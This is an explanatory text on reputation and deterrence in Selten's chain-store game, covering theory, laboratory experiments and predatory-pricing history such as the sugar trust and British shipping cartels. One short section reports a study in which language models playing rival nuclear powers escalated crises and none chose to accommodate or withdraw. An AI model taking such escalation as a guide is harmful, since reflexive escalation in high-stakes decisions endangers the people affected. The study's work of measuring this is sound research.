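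To see why, suppose that customers expected an ordinary firm to work as hard as one that always makes an effort. They would then put a bad meal down to chance and learn nothing from it about which kind of firm they faced. An ordinary firm could skimp without harming its reputation, so it would. Customers must therefore expect it to skimp at least occasionally. It then serves slightly more bad meals than a firm that always makes an effort, and over enough meals customers notice the difference. If customers could observe effort directly, a single lapse would expose the firm, and fear of exposure could keep it working hard forever.

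Fudenberg and Levine's theorem holds the initial doubt fixed and concerns what a very patient player can expect to earn over the whole game. The theorem by Cripps and colleagues holds patience fixed as well and concerns the distant future. A patient firm may collect most of the value of its reputation before customers work out what it is. After that, it can average no more than 1.83 again, and it treats late customers differently from early ones.

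The proof requires every encounter to produce some evidence about the long-lived player, which is not true of Selten's game. If the incumbent's reputation is above *b*, the chance that it is strong is enough to keep every deterrable entrant out. With no entry there are no fights, so observers learn nothing about the incumbent, and its reputation can last indefinitely even if they would have trouble recognising a fight. The reputation is more vulnerable if undeterrable entrants keep coming, because each one gives the incumbent a chance to save money by acquiescing, which observers might not notice.

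A weak incumbent, by contrast, benefits from noise in the news about its type, as in Dilmé and Kolb's model. Wiseman's *Reputation and exogenous private learning* (2009) studies a chain store whose competitors receive signals that would eventually reveal its type. If the signals are noisy enough, a patient weak incumbent still earns more than the minimum its opponents could hold it to. A weak incumbent thus benefits when entrants are well informed about its fights but know little about its type.

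### How a reputation can be renewed

Many reputations do seem to last, and Cripps and colleagues suggest that a realistic model needs some way to renew outsiders' doubt about the incumbent's type. That type may change, for instance when a firm gets new managers. If outsiders can't see the change, they can never be certain which type they are facing.

Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, analyse unobserved replacements of this kind and give a floor for the incumbent's payoff at any point the players might reach. Wolitzky describes the floor for the case in which each period brings the same small chance of a new draw. It is the same as in a new game whose initial doubt equals that chance multiplied by the original doubt. If the chance and the original doubt are both one in a thousand, the incumbent is at least as well placed as a new incumbent with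 a one-in-a-million doubt, even after entrants have become sure that it is weak. In Selten's game, it would then have to fight at most 19 more entrants.

A reputation can't last if the incumbent is replaced too often, because entrants learn little from a fight when a different type of incumbent may soon be in charge. In Wiseman's *Reputation and Impermanent Types* (2006), the chain store switches at random between a type that always fights and one that prefers to acquiesce. It can't maintain any reputation for toughness unless its type is persistent enough. When it is, and the number of markets is large, periods of deterrence alternate with periods of entry. This looks more like an industry with recurring price wars than the original Kreps–Wilson equilibrium does, since there entry is deterred until near the end.

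Forgetting can have a similar effect. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which short-lived players decide how far to trust a long-lived one but can see only its recent conduct. Their trust grows gradually while it behaves well. Once its visible record is clean, it takes advantage of them, and the cycle starts again.

An incumbent may rationally turn down a chance to repair its reputation. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) argues that the choice depends on how likely others are to notice an improvement. Few people want to deal with a partner who has a bad name, so good behaviour may go unseen for a long time and not be worth the effort. The same partner would work hard to keep a good name if it had one. Two incumbents with identical payoffs can therefore behave quite differently for years because of one lucky or unlucky event.

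### Commitments that others see imperfectly

An incumbent may not avoid these problems even if it can bind itself to fight. In Adolph and Wolfstetter's game, the incumbents that could bind themselves never chose to fight, and every entrant came in.

This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, which requires a positive probability that the incumbent will always fight, not just that it can commit itself. Adolph and Wolfstetter's incumbents choose their plans rationally, and entrants, who can work out the choice, assign no probability to a plan of always fighting. If the law forced even one incumbent in a thousand to fight every time, the limit of nine fights would apply again, and a weak incumbent facing a long enough line of entrants would benefit from imitating the law-bound one.

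Announcing a tougher plan doesn't help either, partly because a weak incumbent can announce the same plan without giving anything up. Adolph and Wolfstetter build here on Kyle Bagwell's 1995 finding that the first mover can lose its whole advantage if others observe its move with even a slight error.

If the first mover can randomise, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its value. The economists Sjaak Hurkens and Eric van Damme developed a method of choosing between equilibria that favours this one. Adolph and Wolfstetter call the method unusual because it rejects an equilibrium in which each player strictly prefers their own choice and keeps one in which some players are indifferent between their options. How much damage a small error does to a commitment therefore depends partly on how the players choose between equilibria, which the payoffs alone don't determine.

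Trockel showed that deterrence can arise even when everyone knows the payoffs, if the incumbent must choose its response before it knows whether the entrant will enter. That game has many sequential equilibria, including some with full deterrence and one in which every entrant enters and the incumbent never fights. The incumbent's record helps the players settle on one. Trockel considered this variety an advantage because people differ in how credulous, optimistic or stubborn they are, and so may react differently to the same price war.

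Deterrence is also fragile in Trockel's game. If the players might make small mistakes, an entrant could come in by accident, so the incumbent does better by planning to acquiesce. For a single town, entry followed by acquiescence is the only equilibrium that remains when such mistakes are possible.

Adolph and Wolfstetter's game in effect combines Trockel's with Selten's. An incumbent that secretly binds itself chooses before the entrant moves, as in Trockel's game, while one that can't bind itself chooses afterwards, as in Selten's. The entrants don't know which kind they are facing. If they think binding is too unlikely to keep them out of a single town, Selten's result holds in every town. Trockel's deterrence therefore depends on entrants being sure that the incumbent has already chosen.

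### When the effort to look good drives people away

In all of these models, a reputation at worst fails to help the incumbent or costs more to defend than it is worth. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) found a case in which the desire for a good reputation destroys the business's entire value.

Their example is a car mechanic. Each car needs either a new engine or a cheap tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists can see which repairs a mechanic has done but not which ones the cars needed.

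Suppose a motorist gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one. With an honest mechanic, she gains 1. With a bad one, who chooses the right repair half the time, she loses 0.5 on average. If good mechanics are honest, she should hire a mechanic when the probability that he is bad is below two-thirds.

Now suppose the probability that the mechanic is bad is 0.6 and the car needs a new engine. Bad mechanics replace engines twice as often as good ones, so a replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad and raises the probability to 0.75. Nobody would hire this mechanic again. A tune-up would prove that the mechanic is good, because bad ones never do them. A good mechanic who cares enough about future business will therefore do a tune-up even though the car needs an engine. But a mechanic who always does tune-ups is also wrong half the time, so the motorist shouldn't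 hire that mechanic either.

The same reasoning applies whenever the probability that the mechanic is bad is above one-half, since one engine replacement would then push it past two-thirds. Motorists therefore stop hiring at one-half instead of two-thirds. They would then also stop hiring after a replacement that pushed the probability past one-half, which lowers the limit to one-third, then to one-fifth, one-ninth and so on. If the mechanic is patient enough, even a slight suspicion can end the business. The argument works backwards much as Selten's does, but through levels of suspicion instead of towns. A mechanic who didn't care about future customers would do the right repair, and motorists would be willing to hire one who was probably good.

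Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee fails here because it depends on what opponents can observe, and motorists observe too little. The good mechanic would like to commit to honest repairs, but motorists can't tell some honest repairs from bad ones. Once they stay away, they see no repairs, so the mechanic cannot win them back.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify two features central to this kind of failure. The short-lived players can refuse to take part, and any action by the long-lived player that would make them want to take part may also look like the act of a bad type. A high enough probability that the mechanic is committed to honest repairs can prevent the failure. But if all committed types are rare, it can still happen even when mechanics committed to honest repairs are fairly common relative to other committed types.

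Entrants don't create this problem for Selten's chain store, because it wants them to stay away. The problem could arise if the store also needed suppliers or customers who might misread its price wars.

Limiting what people remember doesn't necessarily help. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* supposes that motorists can see only the most recent periods. If they can see many, bad signs lead them not to hire, later motorists treat the lack of hiring as another bad sign, and the market still collapses. If they can see only a few, they never learn enough to change their decisions, so reputation has no use. No length of memory in between lets them learn something valuable without tempting the mechanic to do needless tune-ups.

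Ely and Välimäki found that repeat customers are a better remedy. A motorist who expects to need many repairs may risk a bad one because she will benefit from what she learns, whereas one who hires a mechanic only once has no reason to take that risk so that others can learn from it. The parties can avoid the loss when they all have long-run objectives.

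## How people play the game in experiments

Selten expected well-informed people to fight early entrants despite the backward-induction argument against doing so. Economists have since paid volunteers to play his game and close variants of it.

Volunteers' choices are easier to record than to explain. A weak incumbent may fight to build a reputation or because the player dislikes being challenged. An entrant who stays out after seeing two fights may have applied Bayes' rule or may simply expect the incumbent to keep fighting. Experimenters can separate some of these explanations by changing one condition at a time. If they remove the later entrants, an incumbent who fights only for reputation should stop, while one who dislikes being challenged should still fight. Removing the strong incumbents also removes Kreps and Wilson's reason for fighting, unless players still doubt that every incumbent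 is weak. The model also predicts which players should react to changes in the payoffs or the number of entrants, and in which direction.

### Fighting when no incumbent is strong

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had a monopolist face eight entrants in turn. A weak monopolist got 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 if the monopolist acquiesced to entry and 70 if it fought. Fighting therefore lost the monopolist 90 points and deterring an entrant gained it 140, so *a*, the ratio of the gain to the loss, was about 1.56, close to the 1.5 in Selten's game. Tingley and Walter (2011) later reused these payoffs in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*.

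Weak incumbents often fought all the early entrants when the experimenters had made some incumbents strong. They also often did so when no incumbents were strong and entrants therefore had no reason to expect a fight, so backward induction describes these incumbents poorly. Jung and colleagues also rejected several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model and found that play departed from more general sequential-equilibrium models too.

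Sundali (1995), in *An experimental investigation of market entry problems*, got a result much closer to Selten's prediction. In three experiments on the original game, entrants came in on 459 of 550 occasions (83 per cent). Some incumbents tried to deter them, mostly without success.

Incumbents can fight often and still deter few entrants, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Experience may also matter. *The Dominance of Reputation in Continuous Time* (Beck, 2024) reports that Jung and colleagues' subjects played the whole game more than 30 times. Sundali suggested that deterrence might work with more entrants or higher payoffs, and Beck cites a follow-up from 2000 in which longer sequences of entrants strengthened reputations.

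A high rate of entry also does not show that entrants reasoned backwards from the last town, because anyone who had just watched the incumbent acquiesce would probably enter too.

Duman (2020), in *Does Informational Equivalence Preserve Strategic Behavior?*, tested Trockel's version of the game, in which the incumbent chooses its response in advance. Entering and acquiescing were the more common choices, but each additional aggressive choice that entrants had seen lowered the odds of entry by about a fifth. Doubling the incumbent's payoff from successful deterrence made incumbents choose to fight more often, but entry did not fall significantly. Entrants who thought about the incumbent's incentives should have stayed out more, so entrants seem to have relied more on extrapolating from past conduct.

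### The doubts that players bring with them

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (1988), Camerer and Weigelt tested the Bayesian explanation with a lending game. A borrower meets eight lenders in turn, and each lender sees how the borrower treated the earlier ones. Repaying a loan is equivalent to fighting an entrant, because it costs the borrower money now but protects a reputation that is useful later. A few borrowers have payoffs that make them prefer to repay, like strong incumbents who prefer to fight. The payoffs are given in *Behavioural Game Theory* by Camerer, Ho and Chong.

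| Outcome | Lender | Normal borrower | Honest borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, repaid | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan, default | −100 | 150 | 0 |

A lender should lend only if she thinks the chance of repayment is above 79 per cent. A normal borrower gives up 90 by repaying, and gains 140 if repaying brings another loan to default on. These amounts are the same as in Jung and colleagues' chain-store game.

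In sequential equilibrium, normal borrowers repay early loans and default more and more often towards the end. After many repetitions, subjects did roughly this. Lenders learned to lend in the early periods and rarely in the last two, when borrowers usually defaulted. But borrowers kept repaying for longer, and repaid more often, than they would in equilibrium.

Camerer and Weigelt explained the difference by a "homemade" prior. Lenders might suspect that some borrowers would repay even when the experimenter's payoffs gave them no reason to. If lenders put the chance of this at 17 per cent, on top of the probability set by the experimenters, the borrowers' behaviour would be rational. For example, if one borrower in ten is honest by design, that is too few to support any lending over eight periods with these payoffs, but the extra 17 percentage points would make the first three lenders sure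 to lend. A similar suspicion could explain why Jung and colleagues' incumbents fought when none of them was strong.

This explanation is hard to test because nobody can observe a homemade doubt, so an analyst can choose whatever size fits the data. The doubt should at least be similar across experiments. With Selten's payoffs, a 17 per cent doubt would keep out all but the last two entrants, yet most of Sundali's entrants came in. Sundali varied the payoffs, so the comparison is only rough.

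Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, tested the model more directly by changing the borrowers' payoffs. Counterintuitively, the model predicts that near the end of the game, lenders will lend more often if default becomes more tempting. This is because an undecided lender has to lend just often enough to make a normal borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. Raising the default payoff from 150 to 200, for instance, should raise the rate of lending from 64 to 74 per cent.

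Neral and Ochs got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but in the opposite direction to what the model predicted. A homemade prior like Camerer and Weigelt's could not explain this, and the prior estimated from the earlier experiment was inconsistent with the one Neral and Ochs estimated from their own. FORRT, an organisation that catalogues replications, lists no attempt to repeat their study. But Camerer, Ho and Chong cite an experiment by Jung and colleagues as further evidence against the model's counterintuitive predictions.

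Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed that borrowers act as teachers. In their model, lenders learn from what has happened to them and to earlier lenders, rather than trying to work out what type of borrower they face. Most borrowers understand this and repay to teach lenders to lend. This resembles Milgrom and Roberts's example of a chain that believes entrants simply expect it to go on as before.

Camerer and colleagues fitted the teaching model to 70 per cent of the sequences in Camerer and Weigelt's data and used it to predict the rest. It predicted 75.8 per cent of choices correctly, slightly more than the 72.3 per cent for a version of the Bayesian model that allows for mistakes. A bigger problem for the Bayesian model is that it fitted best on the assumption that lenders believed 91 per cent of normal borrowers would act as if they were honest, a figure Camerer and colleagues call absurdly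 high. It also missed the sharp rise in defaults in the last two periods, which the teaching model predicted.

If people learn in this way, an incumbent can deter entrants who have never considered whether it might enjoy fighting. But entrants have to learn from its past behavior, and it has no record when the first one arrives.

### Four entrants or eight

Tingley and Walter asked whether people invest more in a reputation when they have more challengers left to face. They recruited subjects at Princeton and told entrants that one incumbent in three was strong. Each incumbent faced a sequence of four or eight entrants, and played four such sequences so that they could learn.

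They also ran a version with a single entrant. Weak incumbents fought only 8 per cent of the time in it, but far more often when later entrants would see the result. A desire to punish entrants therefore explains little of the fighting.

As in Trockel's game, incumbents had to decide in advance whether to fight, which might have led them to underestimate what they would lose by fighting. Tingley and Walter checked this by running the single-entrant version with and without the advance choice, and found virtually no difference.

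The table compares play in the eight-entrant game with the Kreps–Wilson prediction, for weak incumbents that had not yet acquiesced and for entrants who had seen no acquiescence.

| Place in line | Predicted entry | Observed entry | Predicted fighting | Observed fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | Very high | Always | Less than half the time |
| Second and third | None | Falling, but well above zero | Always | More often, but far from always |
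| Fourth to seventh | About 36% | Closer to the prediction | Less and less often | Still common at the seventh |
| Eighth | About 36% | Close to the prediction | Never | Mostly acquiesced |

Under the Kreps–Wilson rule, an undecided entrant stays out with probability 1/*a*, which is about 64 per cent with these payoffs, so it has about a 36 per cent chance of entering.

People played the four-entrant and eight-entrant games in much the same way, although the model predicts less fighting and more entry at the start of the shorter game, where the incumbent has less to protect. More than 80 per cent of first entrants came in when there were four, and the rate with eight was statistically indistinguishable. The clearest difference between the incumbents contradicted the model, as they fought the first entrant 24 percentage points less often in the longer game, where a reputation was worth more.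 Subjects evidently cared whether anyone would see them acquiesce, but they made little use of the exact number of entrants left.

Incumbents also differed from one another more than the average suggests. Many either regularly fought or regularly gave way, and nearly half never tried to build a reputation. One advised future players to "Pick whatever option gives you 160 every time." If all eight entrants come in, this earns 1,280 points. Fighting the first and scaring off the other seven would earn 70 + 7 × 300 = 2,170. Incumbents who fought at the start earned more in later periods. Others learned this with practice, but even in the fourth line, weak incumbents facing eight entrants gave way to the first about half the time.

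Those who did fight tended to go on too long. Jung and colleagues had found that half of the inexperienced weak incumbents who had not yet backed down fought the second-to-last entrant, and the excess was larger in Tingley and Walter's experiment. Tingley and Walter suggest that people don't learn to stop because late mistakes lose them few points. A useless fight near the end loses 90 points, while acquiescing to the first of eight entrants can lose as many as 890. Some subjects may also have disliked looking weak while others were still watching.

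This behaviour looks more like Scherer's demonstration effect than the Kreps–Wilson equilibrium. Early entrants tested the incumbent, and from the third onwards they tended to stay out if it had never backed down. In that equilibrium the first fight carries no information, because weak incumbents fight too, but here many of them acquiesced at once. If half of them do, a fight raises the probability that the incumbent is strong from 33 to 50 per cent. It was therefore reasonable for the first entrants to enter and for later ones to be more careful, whether they used Bayes' rule or just looked at the incumbent's record.

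Tingley and Walter mention that early entrants may also have wanted to narrow the gap between their payoff and the incumbent's. An entrant who stayed out got 95 points while the incumbent got 300, and some subjects complained that the game favoured incumbents. Entering narrowed the gap even if it led to a fight.

### Returning rivals and faster signals

Kreps and Wilson's result is the same whether the incumbent faces one returning rival with known payoffs or a series of entrants. But *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* found that, in the laboratory, a single long-run player challenged the incumbent significantly more often than a series of short-run players did. Incumbents were more predictable than the equilibrium requires, so learning how one behaves was worth more than the theory implies. A returning rival gets the whole benefit of that information, whereas most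 of it goes to others when each rival plays only once.

Beck studied how quickly a reputation forms. An incumbent faced five entrants in turn, and each entrant had to invest for 60 seconds within a three-minute phase to get into the market. In one version, both sides could change their actions at any moment, so the incumbent could start or stop fighting as it watched the entrant invest. In the other, they could act only once a minute. The incumbent's reputation was high from the first round in the continuous version but took about three rounds to develop in the other. Beck attributes the difference to clearer and more frequent signals in the continuous version. Beck found no statistically significant decline in reputation towards the end of either version, although both game-theoretic accounts of a game with a known last entrant predict one.

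Entrants sometimes stay out even without a series of encounters. In *Hunting Unicorns?*, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) studied one incumbent and one potential entrant, and found that the threat of price cuts after entry discouraged entry. These cuts kept prices above cost, which made them a more credible threat than a ruinous price war. Low entry alone therefore doesn't show that an incumbent's reputation is deterring entrants.

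### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each crisis had two players who moved at the same time, so neither had a series of later entrants to deter. The models tracked whether their rival's actions matched its stated intentions, but high credibility on both sides tended to speed up the conflict rather than reliably produce restraint. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw.

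### Small stakes and student subjects

Laboratory experiments are good at showing cause and effect. Tingley and Walter could give weak incumbents the same payoffs with and without later entrants, and so attribute the extra fighting to their presence. Historians cannot rerun a price war or a hostage crisis to make the same comparison. But the subjects in the experiment knew exactly how many entrants would come and how likely the incumbent was to be strong, and they saw a perfect record of its past responses. Outside the laboratory, challengers may know none of these things.

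The sums were small too. Tingley and Walter's subjects earned between $18 and $30 for just under an hour. Larger stakes might make people think harder about the last few entrants, where mistakes cost them least. They might also make an incumbent less willing to take an early loss that could bankrupt it or kill people, which no subject risked.

Bruttel and Glöckner objected that Jung and colleagues had simplified the choices so much that their results were hard to apply to real markets. A subject who can only fight or acquiesce doesn't have to discover predatory pricing or decide how far to cut prices. In a classroom version of another team's richer market experiment, the evidence on incumbents' strategies was mixed, and the incumbents only sometimes achieved a monopoly. Bruttel and Glöckner concluded that economists still lacked a design that reliably produced predatory pricing.

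Experienced managers and political leaders might play better than students. Tingley and Walter reply that Princeton undergraduates also went through a demanding selection, and that leaders vary in ability and temperament too. The results are also harder to apply to governments because Jung and colleagues' subjects could practice the game dozens of times, risking only a few points, while a government may get only one chance to learn how its first challenger will respond.

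## What predatory-pricing cases show about reputation

Price wars have cost firms millions of dollars, compared with the few dollars that laboratory subjects risk. Some of these firms left ledgers, letters and sworn testimony for economists to study. These cases are harder to interpret than an experiment because a firm may cut its prices to keep rivals out or simply to compete.

*Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, defines a price as predatory if it maximises the firm's profit only because it drives out a rival, keeps one from entering or makes one compete less hard. A low price that would be profitable without any of these effects is not predatory. A predator loses money first and has to earn it back later, through higher prices or deterred entry. Lawyers call earning it back recoupment, and most of the argument about predatory pricing is about whether it can happen.

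### McGee's case against the price war

The classic example of a predatory pricer was Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's refining company, which lost an antitrust case in the Supreme Court in 1911. Leslie (2012) recounts in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil* that the Court condemned a range of conduct, including predatory pricing, and that for decades the conventional wisdom was that Standard had priced this way.

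McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, argued that the story of Standard Oil's predatory pricing made no sense. Aaron Director of the University of Chicago Law School had predicted, without investigating the facts, that Standard never systematically used the tactic. McGee doubted this and went through a trial record of more than 11,000 pages to check.

He compares a price war with buying the rival. To push the market price down, a firm has to serve the customers its low price attracts, so it sells more than its rivals and loses more. A firm with 75 per cent of the market sells three times as much as all its competitors combined. If everyone's costs are the same, it loses about three dollars for every dollar they lose. The competitors can also close temporarily and leave the larger firm to bear all the losses. Even if they go bankrupt, their plants survive, and somebody can reopen them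 when the price rises.

A monopolist can avoid the losses of a price war by buying its rival. Suppose a refinery is worth $1 million to its owner under competition, while control of it would bring the monopolist $3 million in future profit. Any price between the two leaves both better off, and the monopoly profits start at once. If the monopolist first spends $600,000 on a price war, the war is worthwhile only if it lowers the purchase price by more than that. McGee thought this very unlikely, because owners who know the low prices are temporary will value their plants almost as highly as before. He suggested looking at what alleged predators had paid for their rivals.

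Standard Oil had bought 123 refineries, and McGee found few specific allegations that it had cut prices to drive out a refiner. He concluded that the company had built its monopoly through mergers.

The comparison depends on the monopolist being free to buy its rivals. McGee made this condition explicit, and modern merger law often prevents a dominant firm from buying its competitors. Buying rivals also has a drawback. In the chain-store game it is a form of acquiescence, and a firm that pays well for its rivals gives others a reason to enter the market. In 1895 Adolph Segal built a sugar refinery in Camden, New Jersey, and sold it to the American sugar trust before it had produced anything, for at least $50,000 more than it had cost him. The plant reportedly had too little water to operate. Segal started building another refinery six years later.

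McGee also counted one rival at a time, so he left out the deterred entrants who make fighting profitable in Milgrom and Roberts's model. A reputation for fighting could also make rivals cheaper to buy. If the $600,000 price war takes only $100,000 off the price of the refinery under attack, it fails McGee's test. But if it also takes $100,000 off each of the next nine refineries because their owners fear similar treatment, it saves $1 million in all. A researcher can therefore detect a reputation from purchase prices, provided the data include firms the monopolist never fought.

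### What the tobacco and sugar trusts paid for their rivals

Malcolm Burns applied this test to the American Tobacco Company in *Predatory Pricing and the Acquisition Cost of Competitors* (1986). A price war can make a rival cheaper to buy by ruining its business, even if the predator gains no reputation, so Burns also checked whether purchase prices fell as the number of past price wars grew. According to *Predation and its rate of return* (Genesove and Mullin, 2006), he found that American Tobacco's price wars lowered the cost of buying both the victims and other existing rivals.

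This is evidence of a reputation, but not necessarily of deterrence, because the firms American Tobacco bought cheaply were already in the market. Deception could also explain the low sale prices of these firms. American Tobacco secretly controlled some supposedly independent companies and made many of its price cuts through them, so that others would expect fierce competition to last. An owner fooled by this might sell cheaply because the whole industry looked unprofitable, without thinking of American Tobacco as a predator. Burns also did not systematically compare the savings with the cost of the price wars, so his result does not show that the wars were profitable.

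Genesove and Mullin made both calculations for the sugar trust. In December 1887, 18 refiners with 80 per cent of the industry's capacity merged, and the price of refined sugar rose by 16 per cent. Two years later Claus Spreckels, who dominated sugar refining in California, opened a large refinery in Philadelphia. The trust fought a price war with him until early 1892, when it bought his plant and those of three local independents. In 1898 two more large refineries opened, one owned by the coffee company Arbuckle Brothers and one by Claus Doscher. The trust fought a second price war until 1900.

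It is unusually easy to check whether a sugar price was below cost, because all the refiners used the same technology. To make 100 pounds of refined sugar, they needed about 107.5 pounds of raw sugar and spent roughly 26 cents on everything else that varied with output. In both wars, the price fell below this cost for weeks at a time. Genesove and Mullin also estimated demand and calculated the lowest prices that ordinary competition between one dominant refiner and several small ones would produce. Prices in the second war often fell below that level, even assuming the refiners had no costs except raw sugar.

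McGee was right that a price war costs the larger firm more. The trust was willing to lose about four dollars to cost the entrants one, but not much more. It let prices recover in summer, when demand for sugar peaked and low prices would have cost it most. It resumed the war in September. The trust also did not immediately fight any of the five smaller firms that entered between the two wars, which had on average less than half of Spreckels's initial capacity. Its president, Henry Havemeyer, said of one existing competitor that "we could make our dividend without fighting him".

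The second war cost the trust about $21.1 million in lost profits. When it ended, Havemeyer merged Doscher's refinery and two others into a company he controlled, and their owners accepted guaranteed dividends of about $424,000 a year. Without the war, the three refineries could have expected to earn between $1.36 million and $4.5 million a year, depending on how hard the industry competed. The table gives the trust's annual return on its $21.1 million for each possible gain.

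| Gain from the second price war | Annual return |
|---|---|
| Cheaper refineries, if the owners would otherwise have expected tough competition | 4.4% |
| Cheaper refineries, if they would otherwise have expected the good margins of the mid-1890s | 19.3% |
| Slower entry after the war, if the war caused all of the slowdown | 10.0% |
| A larger share of the remaining market | 3.7% at most |

The war may therefore have been a good investment, but mainly because of the purchases. Even the return from slower entry depended on them, since it would have been at most 3.2 per cent if the three refineries had stayed independent.

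Entry slowed after the price war. Independent refiners added 613,000 pounds of daily capacity a year before it and 347,000 a year afterwards. The trust's reputation could explain this, but refining had also become less profitable. The average margin over cost fell from 43 cents per 100 pounds in the mid-1890s to 18.5 cents between 1901 and 1914, which would have deterred some entrants even if they hadn't known about the price war.

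The evidence that reputation lowered the purchase prices is better. The three owners accepted payments that would have been fair only if they expected to earn about 4 cents per 100 pounds indefinitely, although they would have earned 13 cents even under tough competition. They probably expected the trust to keep fighting if they refused.

Rivals might instead have taken the low prices as a sign that the trust had low costs. But people in the industry believed that refiners' costs differed by at most 5 cents, which could explain a saving of only about $486,000 a year, roughly half the smallest estimate of what the trust saved. Genesove and Mullin think the three firms might also have been short of money, but found no sign of pressing creditors or unpaid bills.

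The end of the first war suggests that the trust deliberately manipulated its rivals' expectations. By mid-1891 Havemeyer had secretly bought 45 per cent of Spreckels's Philadelphia refinery, so the two sides had largely made peace. But prices fell again that October and stayed low until the three remaining Philadelphia independents agreed to sell. Many independent refiners learned of the stake only from testimony in 1912. As with American Tobacco's disguised subsidiaries, though, the deception may have worked by making the industry's future look bleak rather than by making the trust look tough.

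A price war deters later entrants only if the current entrant ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. The trust rarely achieved this. Spreckels earned about 18 per cent a year on his Philadelphia investment, including the price the trust paid him for it. Arbuckle Brothers, which never sold its refinery, earned nearly 12 per cent. One of the smaller entrants earned more than 28 per cent because it had almost five years without a price war before the second one began.

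Only Doscher lost money. He entered only for the profits from refining, whereas Arbuckle had a patented packaging machine and Spreckels was protecting his business in the West. An observer could reasonably have concluded that the trust was dangerous to a large newcomer with no other business, but that entry was still profitable for most others.

### Which entrants the shipping cartels fought

An incumbent maintaining a reputation for fighting every entrant should fight weak and strong ones alike. In *Entry and Predation*, Scott Morton (1996) tested whether British shipping cartels did so. She collected 47 cases between 1879 and 1929 in which a shipping line entered a cartel-controlled route from Britain to South Africa, India or the Far East. Predatory pricing was legal, and some of the cartel members' letters survive. In one series, the members discuss forcing an entrant called Strick to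 accept unprofitable rates because the trade had no room for him.

The cartels fought only 14 of the 47 entrants. A typical war lasted about three months and halved the price of shipping to the ports the entrant served. Six of the 14 entrants then left, and the cartels admitted the other eight.

The cartels mostly fought weaker entrants. A shipping line less than five years old was about 36 per cent more likely to face a price war than an older one, and lines with large fleets were less likely to face one. *Social Status, Entry and Predation* (Podolny and Scott Morton, 1999) found that the cartels were 40 per cent less likely to fight entrants whose owners had high social status.

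Scott Morton thinks the "long purse" theory fits these results best. In this theory, a firm with more money starts a price war because it expects to outlast a poorer rival. Such a war can be profitable even if no other entrant hears about it, so the firm doesn't need a reputation to justify fighting. A cartel that expects to win is then a strong incumbent in Kreps and Wilson's sense, at least against that rival.

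She also looked for signs of reputation in the timing of the wars. If a cartel's reputation fades during a long peace, the cartel should be more likely to fight the next entrant to restore it. She found that the time since the last war made no significant difference. This is evidence against reputations that fade without regular wars, but not against lasting ones, since a cartel that everyone already feared in 1879 would not have needed to restore its reputation.

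The cartels could also have had a reputation for fighting only certain kinds of entrant. Entrants in Milgrom and Roberts's model suspect only that the incumbent always fights, but shipping owners could see which lines the cartels fought and which they admitted. They may have learned that the cartels fought young firms with little money. A poor line would then have learned nothing about its own prospects from seeing a rich one admitted. Likewise, the sugar trust's tolerance of small refineries would not have reassured the owner of a large one.

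American Tobacco, by contrast, tended to fight its larger rivals. Scott Morton points out that the company was much stronger than any of them, so a larger rival was simply more expensive to buy, and American Tobacco had more to gain from a price war against it.

More fundamentally, Scott Morton could study only the lines that entered. If weak lines usually stayed away because they feared a price war, the few in her data doubted the threat or had unusually good reasons to enter. A perfectly effective reputation would leave no entrants and no price wars to count. Her results can therefore show which entrants the cartels chose to fight, but not how many potential entrants the fights kept out.

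### Fighting in one place to protect another

The chain-store story requires a firm to lose money in one market for the sake of others. In *Empirical tests for predatory reputation*, Von Hohenbalken and West (1986) looked for this behaviour among supermarkets in Edmonton, Canada, which are about as close as real firms come to Selten's chain. A leading chain responded to entry by building new stores close to the entrant's. According to Bolton and colleagues, the new stores' only apparent purpose was to inflict losses, which fell on both the entrant's stores and the chain's own. They also report that the results supported the reputation hypothesis.

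This is a more direct test than purchase prices, since the chain bears its losses in one neighbourhood and would collect the benefit in another. But a chain can withdraw a price cut within days, while it cannot easily recover the cost of a new store. So later entrants might stay away because the city already has too many supermarkets, whatever they believe about how the chain would treat them. Efficiency is also a possible explanation, because two growing chains may choose the same districts for the same reasons. And an entrepreneur who dropped the idea of opening a store would not appear on the map.

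Bolton and colleagues describe a longer fight between telephone companies. Bell's Wisconsin company had only 236 customers in Madison when an independent company entered in 1895 at half Bell's price. Bell cut its rates to a quarter of their original level and kept them low for 13 years, almost certainly below its long-run costs. The entrant still won most of the customers, and after ten years it had 2,500 in the city to Bell's 900. But the entrant earned too little to attract the capital it needed for a long-distance network, and it eventually sold out to Bell for much less than its shareholders had invested.

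Its president was a leader of the independent telephone movement, and newspapers reported the price wars widely, so other companies knew what had happened. Another group that tried to enter Milwaukee could not raise the money. Bell then earned about 10 per cent a year in Milwaukee, while its capital cost 5 or 6 per cent. Bell might never have recovered its 13 years of Madison losses from Madison alone, so Bolton and colleagues look for the gain in its other markets.

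Besides fighting the price war, Bell refused to connect independent companies to its network, bought firms that supplied their equipment and pressed banks not to lend to them. Investors in Milwaukee could have had any of these tactics in mind.

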